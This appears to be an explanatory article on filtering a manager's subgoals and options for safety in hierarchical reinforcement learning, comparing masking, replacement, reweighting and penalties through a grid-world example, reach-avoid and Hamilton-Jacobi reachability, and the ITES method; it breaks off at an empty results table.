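# Filtering a manager's subgoals and options for safety in hierarchical reinforcement learning

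## Managers, workers and filters on commands

Reinforcement learning trains a decision-maker, the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, the environment returns a number called the reward, and training shifts the agent towards behaviour that earned more reward. Hierarchical reinforcement learning splits the agent into two levels. The upper level, the manager, picks a subgoal or a packaged behaviour, then waits while the lower level, the worker, carries out that command step by step. The split helps on long tasks, such as steering a four-legged robot through a maze, because the manager makes only a handful of decisions and the worker handles only short stretches of movement.

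Trial and error is unsuitable where some errors do damage. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) sorts the remedies into three families: designers can shape the reward to favour safe behaviour, add a separate cost and constrain it, or block unsafe actions while the agent is running. In a hierarchy, an obvious place for blocking is the point where the manager passes a command to the worker. A command filter checks commands there and removes, replaces or down-weights those it classifies as unsafe. Each check covers many of the worker's steps, so filtering takes little computation, but the worker may pass through unsafe states between checks on its way to an approved subgoal.

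### Decisions that last many steps

The usual model of the environment is the Markov decision process. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez (2024), in *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning*, write the process as a tuple (S, A, r, P, μ, γ). S is the set of states, A is the set of actions, and r gives the reward for a transition. P(s′ | s, a) is the probability of moving from state s to state s′ after action a, and μ is the distribution of starting states. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. A policy π(a | s) assigns a probability to each action in each state. The aim is to find the policy that maximizes the expected discounted sum of rewards, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + ….

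This tuple has no way to mark a state as forbidden. The simplest addition is an unsafe set, a collection of states that the agent must never enter. Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez describe a milder addition, the constrained Markov decision process, which adds cost functions and limits each, for instance by capping its expected discounted sum. Because such a cap applies to an average, the agent may still occasionally enter a bad state.

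Every action in a Markov decision process lasts one time step, so the model cannot represent a manager whose commands last for several. Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, introduced a longer-lasting choice called an option, defined as a triple ⟨I, π, β⟩. The initiation set I contains the states where the option may start. The policy π picks actions while the option runs. The termination rule β gives the probability that the option ends when the agent reaches a given state. In their example of opening a door, the policy picks the actions for reaching, grasping and turning the knob, the termination rule ends the option once the door is open, and the initiation set contains only states with a door in them.

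While an option runs, its policy picks an action, the environment moves to a new state s′, and the option either ends, with probability β(s′), or picks its next action from there. When it ends, the agent reaches a decision point, where a policy called the manager chooses another option. A rule based only on the current state cannot count steps, so Sutton and colleagues also allow options whose policy and termination depend on everything since the option began, which can then have a time limit.

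A single action is an option that always ends after one step, so a filter designed for options also covers single actions. Sutton and colleagues stress that an option is a policy in the underlying process, open to inspection and change, whereas earlier theory treated extended actions as indivisible units. The initiation set already acts as a simple filter, because a designer can forbid the option in a state by leaving that state out of I.

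In a second kind of hierarchy, the manager chooses a state as the subgoal, and a single worker policy takes that subgoal as an extra input and tries to reach it, so no set of ready-made options is needed. *Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?* (2019) describes a typical two-layer design in which the manager, in the simplest case, issues a new command at fixed intervals. Nachum, Lee and colleagues (2018) built such a system, HIRO, in *Data-Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* and tested it on simulated four-legged robots that had to navigate mazes and push blocks aside. HIRO's subgoals are relative. The manager outputs a desired change g in the robot's position and limbs, and a fixed formula updates g after each step so that the target stays in the same absolute place.

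The designer chooses the length of the interval, which *Generating Adjacency-Constrained Subgoals in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2020) writes as k. The decision points are steps 0, k, 2k and so on. A subgoal can also be a region instead of a single point. *Goal Space Abstraction in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Reachability Analysis* (Zadem, Mover and Nguyen, 2023) divides the states into non-overlapping regions and lets the manager pick one. In options terms, each subgoal is an option that can start in any state, follows the worker's policy for that subgoal, and stops after k steps.

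### Closeness and the route

In a hierarchy of this second kind, the worker needs its own reward, usually minus the distance to the subgoal. For a step from s to s′, HIRO gives the worker a reward of −‖s + g − s′‖, where s + g is the target state set by the manager. *Imagine to Ensure Safety in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Gorbov, Latyshev and Panov, 2026) also starts from minus the distance to the subgoal, −‖φ(s) − g‖. Here g is the subgoal itself, and φ maps a full state into the space of subgoals, for instance by keeping a robot's position and dropping its speed.

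Both formulas use only the worker's position and the subgoal, not the unsafe set, so two states at equal distance from the subgoal earn the same reward even if one is a corridor and the other a pit. The worker also loses reward for every step it spends far from the subgoal, so a detour reduces its reward even if it avoids a hazard. In HIRO, only the manager receives the environment's reward. Adding a hazard penalty to that reward would therefore train the manager, which can respond only by issuing different subgoals.

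An invented example shows the effect. A robot moves up, down, left or right on a grid with columns 0 to 4 and rows 0 to 2. It starts at S = (0,0), the manager's subgoal is G = (4,0), and H = (2,0) is a hazard.

```
row 2    .  .  .  .  .
row 1    .  .  .  .  .
row 0    S  .  H  .  G
col      0  1  2  3  4
```

The unsafe set contains only the hazard. Entering it counts as a failure, but the robot can keep moving. The exposed cells, (1,0), (3,0) and (2,1), share an edge with the hazard, and a move from any of them slips into it with probability 0.1. The command ends when the robot arrives or after 8 moves. The three routes that matter are the direct route along row 0 and two detours, which climb at column 0, cross, and come down at column 4. The near detour crosses along row 1 and makes one move from an exposed cell, (2,1). The wide detour crosses along row 2 and touches no exposed cell.

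| Route | Moves | Worker's total reward if nothing slips | Probability of never entering the hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 4 | −6.0 | 0 |
| Near detour | 6 | −11.9 | 0.9 |
| Wide detour | 8 | −20.3 | 1 |

The rewards come from adding up the robot's straight-line distances to (4,0) after each move. These distances are 3, 2, 1 and 0 on the direct route, and 4.12, 3.16, 2.24, 1.41, 1 and 0 on the near detour. No route can beat the direct one, because after t moves the robot has advanced at most t columns and is at least 4 − t away, and only the direct route keeps it exactly that far away after every move. Slips hardly affect the ranking. On the direct route, a slip on the last move, from (3,0), can throw the robot back into the hazard, which lowers the expected total to about −6.3, while the near detour's total falls to about −12.0.

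A worker trained on closeness to its subgoal therefore walks straight through the hazard, and more training only makes it do so more reliably. The manager's command passes the most obvious safety test, because the subgoal (4,0) is outside the unsafe set. Gorbov and colleagues describe the same problem in robots, which may break a safety constraint on the way to a safe subgoal by accelerating too hard.

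### Four forms of command filter

Suppose instead that the manager has three options, one for each route. Its command now determines the route, so a filter on commands can affect which route is taken. Let Π(o | s) be the probability that the manager issues command o in state s. There are four ways in the literature to act on a judgement about o. Researchers developed most of them for single actions, but the same formulas apply to commands.

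Masking takes unsafe commands off the menu before the manager chooses. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, set it up with a shield, a filter that they compute from a safety specification and an abstract model of the environment, and which gives the agent a list of safe actions at each step. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, state the rule exactly. With a verdict φ(s, o) that equals 1 if the check verifies the command as safe and 0 otherwise, the masked manager is

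Π_mask(o | s) = φ(s, o) Π(o | s) / Σ φ(s, o′) Π(o′ | s),

where the sum runs over all available commands o′. Unverified commands get probability zero and the rest keep their relative weights.

When the check produces a probability, a threshold determines whether the command passes. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a shield that keeps an action if some continuation is safe over the next h steps with probability at least 1 − θ. On the grid, θ = 0.05 allows only the wide detour, while θ = 0.1 also allows the near detour. The shield doesn't account for risks taken on earlier trips. If the manager sends the robot along the near detour on ten separate trips, every trip passes the check at θ = 0.1, but the probability that the robot enters the hazard at least once is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, about 65 per cent.

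Replacing lets the manager choose from the full set, then overwrites any choice that fails the safety check. The worker receives o if φ(s, o) = 1 and a substitute ψ(s) otherwise. Krasowski and colleagues found two common substitutes: a random draw from the verified choices, or a failsafe controller, which is the only feasible one when there is no time to verify every choice. They also describe projection, which picks the verified choice nearest to the proposed one. Projection suits subgoals, which have coordinates, but a list of named options may have no sensible measure of distance.

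Masking and replacing can use the same safety check. *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (2022) notes that a masking shield becomes a replacing one if it picks an action from its safe list, preferably the agent's own if that is on the list. The two affect training differently. Könighofer and colleagues warn that overwriting an action can slow exploration and break the link between a choice and its reward, and they therefore credit the reward to the action that the shield chose. If the manager asks for the direct route and the filter sends the robot on a wide detour, the training record should show the detour. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that a shield that intervenes only at the last moment can make a system oscillate at the edge of the safe region.

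In the one broad comparison, Krasowski and colleagues tested replacement, projection and masking on a pendulum and a simulated quadrotor, and all three kept the system safe. Despite its drawbacks, replacement gave the best average performance over five learning algorithms. That ranking may not hold for commands, because those agents had no manager and a substitute that lasts one time step interferes much less than one that lasts eight. Whether the shield is present during training also matters. In *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (2023), agents that trained with the shield learned near-optimal behaviour within its limits, whereas a shield added after training could conflict with an unsafe strategy the agent had already learned.

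Reweighting multiplies each command's probability by an estimate of its safety. Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*, apply it to options:

Π⁺(o | s) = P(safe | s, o) Π(o | s) / Σ P(safe | s, o′) Π(o′ | s).

This is the masking formula with a probability instead of a yes-or-no verdict, and the two give the same result if every estimate is 0 or 1. A risky command stays available unless its estimated probability of being safe is 0. A manager that picks the three routes equally often enters the hazard on 37 per cent of its commands. Reweighting gives the near detour 47 per cent, the wide one 53 per cent and the direct route nothing, which lowers the hazard rate to about 5 per cent. But reweighting barely changes a strong preference for a moderately risky command. A manager that already prefers the near detour to the wide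 one by 99 to 1 still picks it 98.9 per cent of the time.

The fourth form acts only during training. The designer adds a penalty to the manager's loss, the quantity that training minimises, so that the manager learns to avoid commands with a poor safety score. Gorbov and colleagues take a loss that rewards useful subgoals, subtract a weighted estimate of the probability that the subgoal is safe, and add a term for the expected future cost. After training, no filter checks the manager's commands before they reach the worker. Krasowski and colleagues class such methods as soft constraints, which give no formal guarantee and can be unsafe early in training. Könighofer and colleagues note that an agent penalised for unsafe actions may still pick one after training.

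The effect of a penalty depends on its size. If the grid's manager loses 1 point for each move and d points for entering the hazard, its expected loss is 4 + d on the direct route, 6 + 0.1d on the near detour and 8 on the wide detour, ignoring the extra moves that slips cause. The direct route has the lowest loss when d is below 2.2, the near detour when d is between 2.2 and 20, and the wide detour when d is above 20. *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* tried penalties of 0, 10, 100 and 1,000 on its own tasks; on the grid, the first three would produce three different routes. The designer has to know the right order of magnitude beforehand, and on a real task it isn't given.

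Only masking and replacing can forbid a command that is risky but not certain to fail. Reweighting excludes a command only when its estimated safety is exactly zero, and a penalty excludes none. What a mask or a replacing filter forbids depends on the verdict φ. Könighofer and colleagues stress that a shield's guarantee is always relative to its model of the world. If no safe choice exists, no shield exists either, and they advise lowering the requirement where possible. A manager therefore needs at least one safe command at every decision point, including those that the worker reaches in a worse position than planned.

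Without the three ready-made routes, the manager again issues the single subgoal (4,0). If φ checks only whether the subgoal lies outside the unsafe set, it returns 1. A mask then keeps the command, a replacing filter passes it on unchanged, and the worker starts along row 0.

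## Safe destinations, reachable destinations and safe routes

To catch a command like (4,0), the designer of a filter has to distinguish three properties of a subgoal. Let T be the set of states that count as reaching the subgoal, U the unsafe set, and k the number of steps the worker has. The subgoal is a safe destination if T and U have no state in common. It is reachable if the worker can get into T within k steps. It has a safe route if the worker can get into T within k steps without entering U on the way.

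On the grid, (4,0) is always a safe destination, but it can't be reached in 3 moves. It can be reached in 4 if there is no slip, but only through the hazard at (2,0). A subgoal can therefore be both safe and reachable and still be a bad command because it has no safe route.

### What work on subgoal reachability measures

Papers on hierarchical reinforcement learning discuss "reachability" a great deal, usually because they aim at efficient training. A worker that keeps failing to reach distant subgoals learns little from them. *Generating Adjacency-Constrained Subgoals in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* presents a method, HRAC, that steers the manager towards subgoals the worker could reach before the next decision point. It measures how far apart two states are by the shortest transition distance,

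d(s₁, s₂) = min over π of E[number of steps until π, starting in s₁, first hits s₂].

A subgoal is k-step adjacent to the current state if this distance is at most k. The definition contains no unsafe set, so the minimum is over all policies, including those that pass through unsafe states. On the grid, the distance from S to (4,0) is about 4.22, which is four moves along row 0 plus a little for slips that send the robot back from (3,0). With k = 8, the subgoal is therefore adjacent to S, even though the policy that achieves this distance passes through the hazard.

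HRAC's main theorem assumes a deterministic environment in which every state can be reached from every other. Under these assumptions, any subgoal k or more steps away has a substitute within k steps that makes an optimal worker take the same k actions. Restricting the manager to adjacent subgoals therefore doesn't reduce its reward, but it doesn't remove unsafe behaviour either. If we ignore the slips and set k to 3, the substitute for (4,0) is (3,0), which is also outside the unsafe set, and the shortest path to it goes through the same hazard.

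Computing the distance exactly is often as hard as training an optimal worker, so HRAC uses a yes-or-no label for each pair of states. It stores these labels in a matrix built from the agent's trajectories. In *Adjacency constraint for efficient hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2021), a longer treatment of the method, each newly visited state adds a row and a column of zeros. A pair therefore counts as non-adjacent until a trajectory provides evidence that it is adjacent, and a trajectory through the hazard counts as much as one around it.

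A neural network ψ then learns to place adjacent states close together and other states further apart. *HG2P* (2024) writes the resulting estimate as max(‖ψ(φ(s₁)) − ψ(φ(s₂))‖ − ζ, 0), where φ maps states to subgoals and ζ is the cutoff for k steps. HRAC adds a penalty of this kind to the manager's training loss, so even reachability is only a soft constraint. In one of HRAC's test tasks, a four-legged robot must collect apples and avoid bombs, but only the manager receives the environment's reward, as in HIRO.

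GARA, the region-based method of Zadem and colleagues, tests where the current worker ends up, rather than where the best possible worker could. For a starting region G and a target region G′, let R_k(G, G′) be the set of states that the worker reaches from G after pursuing G′ for k steps. GARA aims for every such set to lie either wholly inside G′ or wholly outside it. If some states in G lead to the target and others don't, it splits G and repeats the test on the parts. A neural network predicts the state after k steps, and a verification tool, Ai2, estimates the network's outputs for a whole region at once.

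This is a more informative test than adjacency, but R_k contains only end states. If S and (4,0) are single-cell regions on the grid, there are no slips and k is 4, the distance-driven worker arrives, R₄ lies inside the target, and nothing triggers GARA to split a region. GARA's experiment, 20 runs in a U-shaped maze, measured how quickly the agent learned to find the exit. GARA approached the success rate of a hierarchy with hand-made regions, while HIRO failed to solve the maze in the same time.

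In *Reconciling Spatial and Temporal Abstractions for Goal Representation*, Zadem, Mover and Nguyen (2024) extend GARA to three levels with an algorithm called STAR. The top level picks a region, the middle level picks intermediate states on the way to it, and the worker pursues those states. Zadem et al. criticise adjacency relations like HRAC's for leaving out which goals a specific policy can reach, and the same criticism applies to safety. Like GARA, though, STAR splits regions by where the worker can get to, and it rewards the two lower levels for closeness, so it has the same gap.

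In *Bidirectional-Reachable Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Mutually Responsive Policies*, Luo, Ji and colleagues (2024) score a subgoal by dividing the worker's final distance from it by the initial distance, so lower is better and the route doesn't count. Starting 10 away and ending 3 away gives 0.3, which is better than the 0.4 from starting 5 away and ending 2 away. They consider it an advantage that the score is "independent of the intermediate exploration process", because this separates the manager's job from the worker's, and they may well be right about training speed. On the grid, though, all three routes start at distance 4 and end at distance 0 (if nothing slips), so all three get a perfect score.

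### The probability of arriving safely

To take account of the route, a check has to follow the worker step by step. The reach-avoid probability is the probability of getting into T within a time limit without entering U first. Let p_j(s) be this probability from state s with j steps left, for a worker with policy π. It is 0 if s is in U, and 1 if s is in T but not in U. In all other states p₀(s) = 0, and for j ≥ 1

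p_j(s) = Σₐ π(a | s) Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) p_{j−1}(s′).

The computation runs backwards from the deadline, filling in every state with no steps left, then with one step left, and so on up to k. In *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Ganai, Gong and colleagues (2023) credit earlier work with the theory behind this method, for both finite and infinite time limits. Most importantly, a route that enters the unsafe set U counts as a failure even if it later reaches the subgoal.

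The same recursion gives the best possible result if the sum over actions is replaced by a maximum. In the grid with (4,0) as the target and one move left, (4,1) has value 1 because the robot can step down into the target. The cell (3,0) has value 0.9 because the move to the target slips into the hazard one time in ten. With three moves left, (2,1) has value 0.9 because the robot risks a slip on the way to (3,1), from which two safe moves reach the target. With six moves left, the values are as follows.

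```
row 2    1     1     1     1     1
row 1    0.9   1     0.9   1     1
row 0    0.9   0.81  0     0.9   1
col      0     1     2     3     4
```

The start, at bottom left, has a value of 0.9. The cell (1,0) has only 0.81 because a robot there has to leave one exposed cell and then cross another, (2,1). Although (1,1) and (0,1) both lie on the near detour, (1,1) has a higher value because six moves are just enough to climb to row 2 and go over the top from there, but not from (0,1). The best action therefore depends on the time left as well as the robot's position. With eight moves, the start also has a value of 1.

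### Best route, actual route, any route

The recursion has three versions, which treat the choice of action differently. Taking the maximum over actions gives the value of the best available route. Using the worker's own policy gives the value of the route this worker takes. Taking the minimum gives a lower bound on the value of any route a worker might take. The worker's value always lies between the other two.

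| Route from S to (4,0) | Action used in the recursion | 4 moves | 6 moves | 8 moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best available | The one with the highest value | 0 | 0.9 | 1 |
| The distance-driven worker's | The one the worker picks | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Any a worker might take | The one with the lowest value | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A low best-route value is a sound reason to refuse a command, since no worker can do better. A high value shows only that a good enough worker could succeed. Raising the limit from 4 moves to 8 lifts the best-route value of (4,0) from 0 to 1, but the distance-driven worker still enters the hazard every time. The extra time therefore makes a filter based on the best route more misleading.

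The any-route value has the opposite fault. A high value would let the manager delegate without any information about the worker, but on the grid the value is 0 in every cell except the target, because a worker could move back and forth until time ran out. Dropping the requirement to arrive would not raise the value at S, because a bad worker can get from there into the hazard in two moves. The worst case is useful only with some limit on how far the worker may stray, and methods based on forward reachable sets supply that limit.

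The worker's own value is the one that matters if the manager is going to give the worker the command. Computing it requires knowing the worker's policy and the transition probabilities, and the result goes out of date whenever the worker trains further. Without a model of the transitions, a method such as ITES, by Gorbov and colleagues, has to estimate a subgoal's safety from experience.

A manager with access to this value can also replace an unsafe command with a series of safe ones, rather than only refuse it. Suppose it issues (0,2), then (4,2), then (4,0). The same distance-driven worker that earlier walked into the hazard now goes straight to each subgoal, first up column 0, then along row 2, then down column 4. All three commands have a worker's value of 1, and the trip takes 8 moves. A filter based on the best route does not favor these commands over the single command (4,0), because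 with 8 moves it gives them all a score of 1.

### Angelic semantics and delegation

One branch of planning relies on the best route. *Hierarchical Planning for Mobile Manipulation*, by Wolfe, Marthi and Russell, describes planners that start from high-level actions, such as moving an object to its place, and refine them into smaller steps until only motor commands remain. The simplest approach chooses the entire high-level plan before considering any details, which can produce a bad plan. For example, a one-armed robot has to put a cookbook on a shelf and take a remote control off it. A planner that ignores the details may schedule the book first, and the book then blocks the remote.

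Their remedy, which the three had proposed in earlier work, is an "angelic semantics" for high-level actions. It gives the planner upper and lower bounds on the set of states that each action can reach through some choice of refinement. The planner can often use these bounds to prove that a high-level plan will or won't work before filling in the details. According to the course slides *11 Automated Planning*, a sequence of high-level actions achieves the goal if its reachable set intersects the goal set. The reachable set doesn't have to lie inside the goal set, because one refinement that reaches the goal is enough.

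The term "angelic" comes from the theory of programs that leave some choices open. *Synthesis of Strategies Using the Hoare Logic of Angelic and Demonic Nondeterminism* (2016) separates the angel's choices, for which one can design a strategy, from the demon's, which are "beyond our control". A planner that refines its own actions can treat the route as an angelic choice because it also chooses the route. On the grid, it would first prove that (4,0) has a best-route value of 1 with 8 moves, then search for the refinement that achieves this, find the wide detour and follow it.

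A manager in hierarchical reinforcement learning chooses only the destination. It issues the subgoal (4,0), and the worker's policy, shaped by a reward for closeness to that subgoal, determines the route. The worker doesn't choose routes adversarially, but it doesn't look for the route that made the subgoal seem safe either.

*Admissible Abstractions for Near-optimal Task and Motion Planning* (Vega-Brown and Roy, 2018), which uses angelic planning, defines an abstract operator as a set of concrete paths and values it by the lowest-cost path in the set. Its upper bound on cost is a worst case only over starting states. From each starting state, the bound still assumes the best path to the target set. This is the right assumption for planning, and in the paper's experiments it made it possible to find near-optimal plans in problems with 10¹³ states. But a manager would be wrong to treat the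 upper bound as a limit on what its worker might do.

Planning for an uncooperative environment doesn't guarantee that the worker will take a safe route either. *Abstraction of Nondeterministic Situation Calculus Action Theories* (2023) proves that, if the agent can always carry its high-level actions to completion, any high-level plan that succeeds whatever the environment does has some low-level refinement that does too. This treats the environment's choices as adversarial (demonic) but still assumes that the refinement is chosen favorably (angelic). A manager could therefore allow for every possible slip on the grid and still be wrong about which refinement the worker will follow.

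Vega-Brown and Roy's operators suggest a different kind of command. An operator can be defined as all the paths that stay inside one region and end in another. On the grid, the first region could be column 0, row 2 and column 4, with (4,0) as the end. No cell in this corridor is exposed, so every route that obeys the command is safe and the manager can leave the choice of route to the worker. But the worker has to stay in the corridor, and a reward for closeness to (4,0) gives it no reason to do so.

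### A subgoal that leaves out speed

The worker's own reach-avoid probability has given the right answer so far, but it fails when the subgoal specifies too little of the state. Suppose a robot stands still at column 0 of a straight track, with a drop from column 4 onwards. At each step it can change its speed by at most 1, and it then moves forward by its new speed in columns. The manager's subgoal is column 3, at any speed.

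The distance-driven worker accelerates to speed 1 and then to speed 2, which takes it to column 1 and then column 3. This earns a total reward of −2, while moving at speed 1 throughout takes three steps and earns −3, so the worker takes the faster route. It arrives within two steps without touching the drop, and the command has a reach-avoid probability of 1 for both the best route and this worker. The command then ends, but on the next step the robot can slow down only to speed 1, which carries it over the edge.

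The error comes from the map φ from states to subgoals, which sends column 3 at speed 1 and column 3 at speed 2 to the same subgoal. The recursion doesn't cause the error, because it stops at T, which contains every speed. Zadem and colleagues point out in the STAR paper that learned adjacency relations typically use a few dimensions chosen in advance, such as x and y position, and that the relation gets harder to learn as dimensions are added.

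GARA works with full states, so it might detect the difference in speed. In the U-shaped maze, it split some regions by the sign of the velocity. On the track, a robot at column 3 that tries to stay there succeeds from speed 1 but not from speed 2, so the region would fail GARA's test and GARA would split it. But this requires the agent to have explored that transition, and GARA would still treat the drop as just another region.

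The direct fix is to change the subgoal to "column 3 at speed 1 or less". The best-route value is then 0 with two steps and 1 with three. The worker's value is 0 because it passes through column 3 at speed 2 and falls, so a filter that uses this value now rejects the command. The manager could instead set columns 1, 2 and 3 as subgoals in turn, which keeps the same worker at speed 1 throughout.

### Safe states with no safe way out

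The right speed limit was easy to choose on the track, but in general the designer needs to know which states make a later violation unavoidable. Ganai and colleagues (2023) distinguish the safe set, the states at which there is no violation, from the feasible set of a policy, the states from which that policy never reaches a violation. Column 3 at speed 2 is in the safe set but not in the feasible set of any policy.

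An algorithm can find such states by working backwards from the unsafe set. It starts with U, adds every state from which all available actions lead into the set, and repeats until no more states qualify. The result is a backward reachable set, which here contains the states from which failure is unavoidable. The same term also covers the states from which a system can reach a goal. On the track, a robot at speed v that brakes as hard as it can still covers v(v − 1)/2 more columns. It cannot avoid the drop if its column plus this distance is 4 or more. A robot in column 2 at speed 2 can stop at column 3, but one in column 1 at speed 3 cannot stop in time, even though the drop is three columns away.

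Hamilton-Jacobi reachability does the same for systems with continuous states and motion, such as aircraft. Ganai, Gao and Herbert (2024), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning*, survey the field. The designer supplies a function h(s) that is 0 where there is no violation and positive where there is one. A value function V(s) then gives the largest violation on the path from s when the controller keeps it as small as possible. Without disturbances, and in discrete time, it satisfies

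V(s) = max{h(s), min over a of V(s′)},

where s′ is the state that action a leads to. If V(s) = 0, some controller can stay safe from s forever. The full version also lets a disturbance, within fixed bounds, push the system in the worst direction. In continuous time V solves a partial differential equation of the Hamilton-Jacobi type, hence the name.

A related formula handles reaching and avoiding together. Let l(s) be zero or negative exactly on the target and g(s) positive exactly on the unsafe set. A path s₀, s₁, … then gets the score

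min over t of max{l(s_t), max over τ ≤ t of g(s_τ)}.

The inner maximum is the worst safety value up to time t, so the score is zero or negative only if the path reaches the target before touching anything unsafe. The direct route on the grid has a positive score, even though it ends at the target.

Because V takes the minimum over actions, it is another best-route value. In their survey, Ganai and colleagues define the largest feasible set as the union of the feasible sets of all policies, so a state belongs to it if at least one policy can stay safe from there. The worker's feasible set may be much smaller. Several systems in the survey handle this by letting a learned controller act while the value function shows a margin of safety, then switching to the optimal safe controller when the margin runs out. The best-route value is then trustworthy for the same reason as in angelic planning,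 because the system can execute the policy that achieves it. This reason doesn't apply when a manager uses V only to approve subgoals and then leaves its ordinary worker in charge.

When the worker can slip at random, feasibility becomes a matter of degree. Ganai and colleagues' 2023 paper replaces the yes-or-no test with φ^π(s), the probability that policy π ever enters the unsafe set from s. On the grid, even the safest policy has a 0.1 probability of failure from each of the three exposed cells. Suppose the manager sets (1,0), next to the start, as the subgoal. It passes the destination check because the cell is outside the unsafe set, and it passes the reach-avoid check because the worker reaches the cell in one move with probability 1. But any subgoal the manager sets next carries at least a 10 per cent risk of failure. To catch this, the filter has to restrict the target to states where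 φ^π is low enough, with π being the policy the worker will follow from there.

These computations take little computing time on a grid of 15 cells. The survey reports that the standard Hamilton-Jacobi method, which divides the state space into a fine grid, has worked in practice for at most six dimensions, because the computation it needs grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Methods that learn V from experience have handled up to 112 dimensions, in one system with laser-ranging sensors. But a learned V is an approximation, and the survey lists checking that such approximations preserve the safety guarantee as an open challenge.

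## Learning which subgoals are safe

The manager of a four-legged robot in a maze usually has no model for computing reach-avoid probabilities, so it has to learn from experience which subgoals are safe. Gorbov and colleagues built ITES (Imagine To Ensure Safety) by adding three learned predictors to HRAC, which steers the manager towards nearby subgoals. A cost model scores places by cost, a cost critic predicts how much cost will follow a command, and a world model predicts the robot's next state so that the worker can train on imagined movements.

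### Scoring a place

The cost model C_M(g, s) takes a subgoal g and the robot's local observations s, and estimates the probability that g is a safe place. In the main experiments, the environment assigns a cost of 1 to every unsafe state and 0 to all others, so every state the robot visits is labelled, and a small neural network learns to predict these labels. Gorbov and colleagues train the network on a balanced mix of safe and unsafe states. They prefer a probability to a yes-or-no classification because a manager that maximises the probability tends to place its subgoals well away from the boundary of the unsafe region.

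On the grid, a well-trained cost model would give (2,0) a score near 0 and (4,0) a score near 1. The score reflects only whether a subgoal is a safe destination, while the option-safety estimates of Ascari and colleagues cover the whole execution of a command.

The cost model also needs a lot of data on hazards. Before the main training starts, the robot takes 30,000 random steps, after which the model identifies only 20 to 30 per cent of the hazardous states in one of the mazes. It becomes competent after about 500,000 steps, or 1,000 full-length episodes. Until then, the manager uses wrong scores for many hazards. In a simulator these mistakes only waste computing time, but a real robot would make many of them physically.

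### The manager's loss

The manager learns to issue subgoals that minimise

L = −Q(s, g) + β₁ L_adj(s, g) − β₂ C_M(g, s) + λ Q_c(s, g).

Q is the reward the manager can expect after issuing g in state s. L_adj is HRAC's penalty for subgoals that are too far away. C_M is the cost model's score, and Q_c is the cost critic's estimate of the discounted cost over the rest of the episode. The designer fixes the weights β₁ and β₂ by trial and error, while the algorithm adjusts λ during training.

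Gorbov and colleagues found that the cost model was not enough to produce good subgoals. The manager could learn to choose safe places behind an obstacle, which the worker could reach only by a long detour it had not learned to make. HRAC's penalty should discourage such subgoals because the detour is long, but a good safety score can outweigh one penalty among several. They therefore added the last term. The critic learns from the cost the worker incurred while pursuing each subgoal, so it takes the route into account. On the grid, it would learn that (4,0) costs about 1 when issued from the start.

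The multiplier λ sets the price of cost. With a cost limit d, the update is

λ ← max(0, λ + Q_c(s, g) − d).

The penalty λ rises while the expected cost is over the limit and falls while it is under, so the designer doesn't have to guess its size, as with a fixed penalty. Suppose the grid's manager can command any of the three routes and loses 1 point per move plus λ for each entry into the hazard. With a limit of 0.05 entries per trip, λ starts at 0 and the manager takes the direct route. Each update then adds 0.95 to λ, and after three updates the near detour becomes the better choice. The near detour still causes 0.1 entries per trip, so λ rises by 0.05 per update until it passes 20 and the manager switches to the wide detour. The entry rate is now under the limit, so λ falls until the near detour is the better choice again. The manager then keeps alternating between the two detours and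 enters the hazard on about one trip in twenty.

That satisfies the limit, because the limit applies to an average. Only a limit of 0 would make the manager settle on the wide detour. Gorbov and colleagues themselves list the instability of such multipliers as a weakness of earlier safe methods, yet ITES keeps one in its manager. Midway through an episode, the limit is also looser than it looks, because Q_c leaves out the cost the robot has already incurred and discounts future cost.

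Like any penalty, these terms don't block a subgoal: the worker receives it even if the cost model would score it close to 0.

### Imagined steps for the worker

ITES also trains the worker to take a safer route. From a state s, the current worker picks an action and the world model predicts the next state. This repeats for n steps, with n drawn at random between 1 and k − 1. The cost model then scores the predicted position, and a higher score lowers the worker's loss. The world model is an ensemble of eight small networks, whose predictions ITES averages to reduce errors.

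Only the last imagined state is scored. Gorbov and colleagues also tried summing the scores along the whole imagined path, but training became less stable and the results less safe. They attribute this to exploding gradients and prediction errors that build up over 10 to 20 imagined steps. They argue that because n is random, a single score is an unbiased estimate of the average safety along the path.

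Average safety is a weaker standard than the reach-avoid probability. The manager in the maze experiments issues a subgoal every 20 steps, so n runs from 1 to 19. If one of those 19 imagined states is in the unsafe set and the models are perfect, the average safety is 18/19, or about 0.95, but the reach-avoid probability is 0. A worker that briefly enters the unsafe set to shorten its path therefore loses little, and whether it takes the longer way depends on how heavily the designer weights safety. That weight is 6 in the maze and pushing tasks and 0.001 in Safety Gym, an older set of short navigation tasks. The manager's corresponding weight β₂ drops from 800 to 10. Reward scales differ between these tasks, so the weights are hard to compare, but someone setting up ITES for a new robot would have to search a wide range.

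The ITES algorithm uses the world model's predictions only in the training loss, and the robot executes the worker's actions without checking them first. The paper's introduction, however, describes the world model as a way to verify those actions before execution.

### Success and cost in the maze and pushing tasks

Gorbov and colleagues built two test environments. In SafeAntMaze, a simulated four-legged robot with eight joints walks to a goal through a C-shaped or W-shaped maze, and each step it spends too close to a wall adds 1 to the safety cost. In SafePusher, a robot arm with seven joints pushes an object to a target, and each step the object spends in a hazardous area adds 1. The table compares ITES with the most successful single-policy method (one without a manager) on each task. The figures are averages over five training runs with different random seeds.

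| Task | Steps per episode | Cost limit | ITES success rate | ITES cost | Best single-policy success rate and its cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
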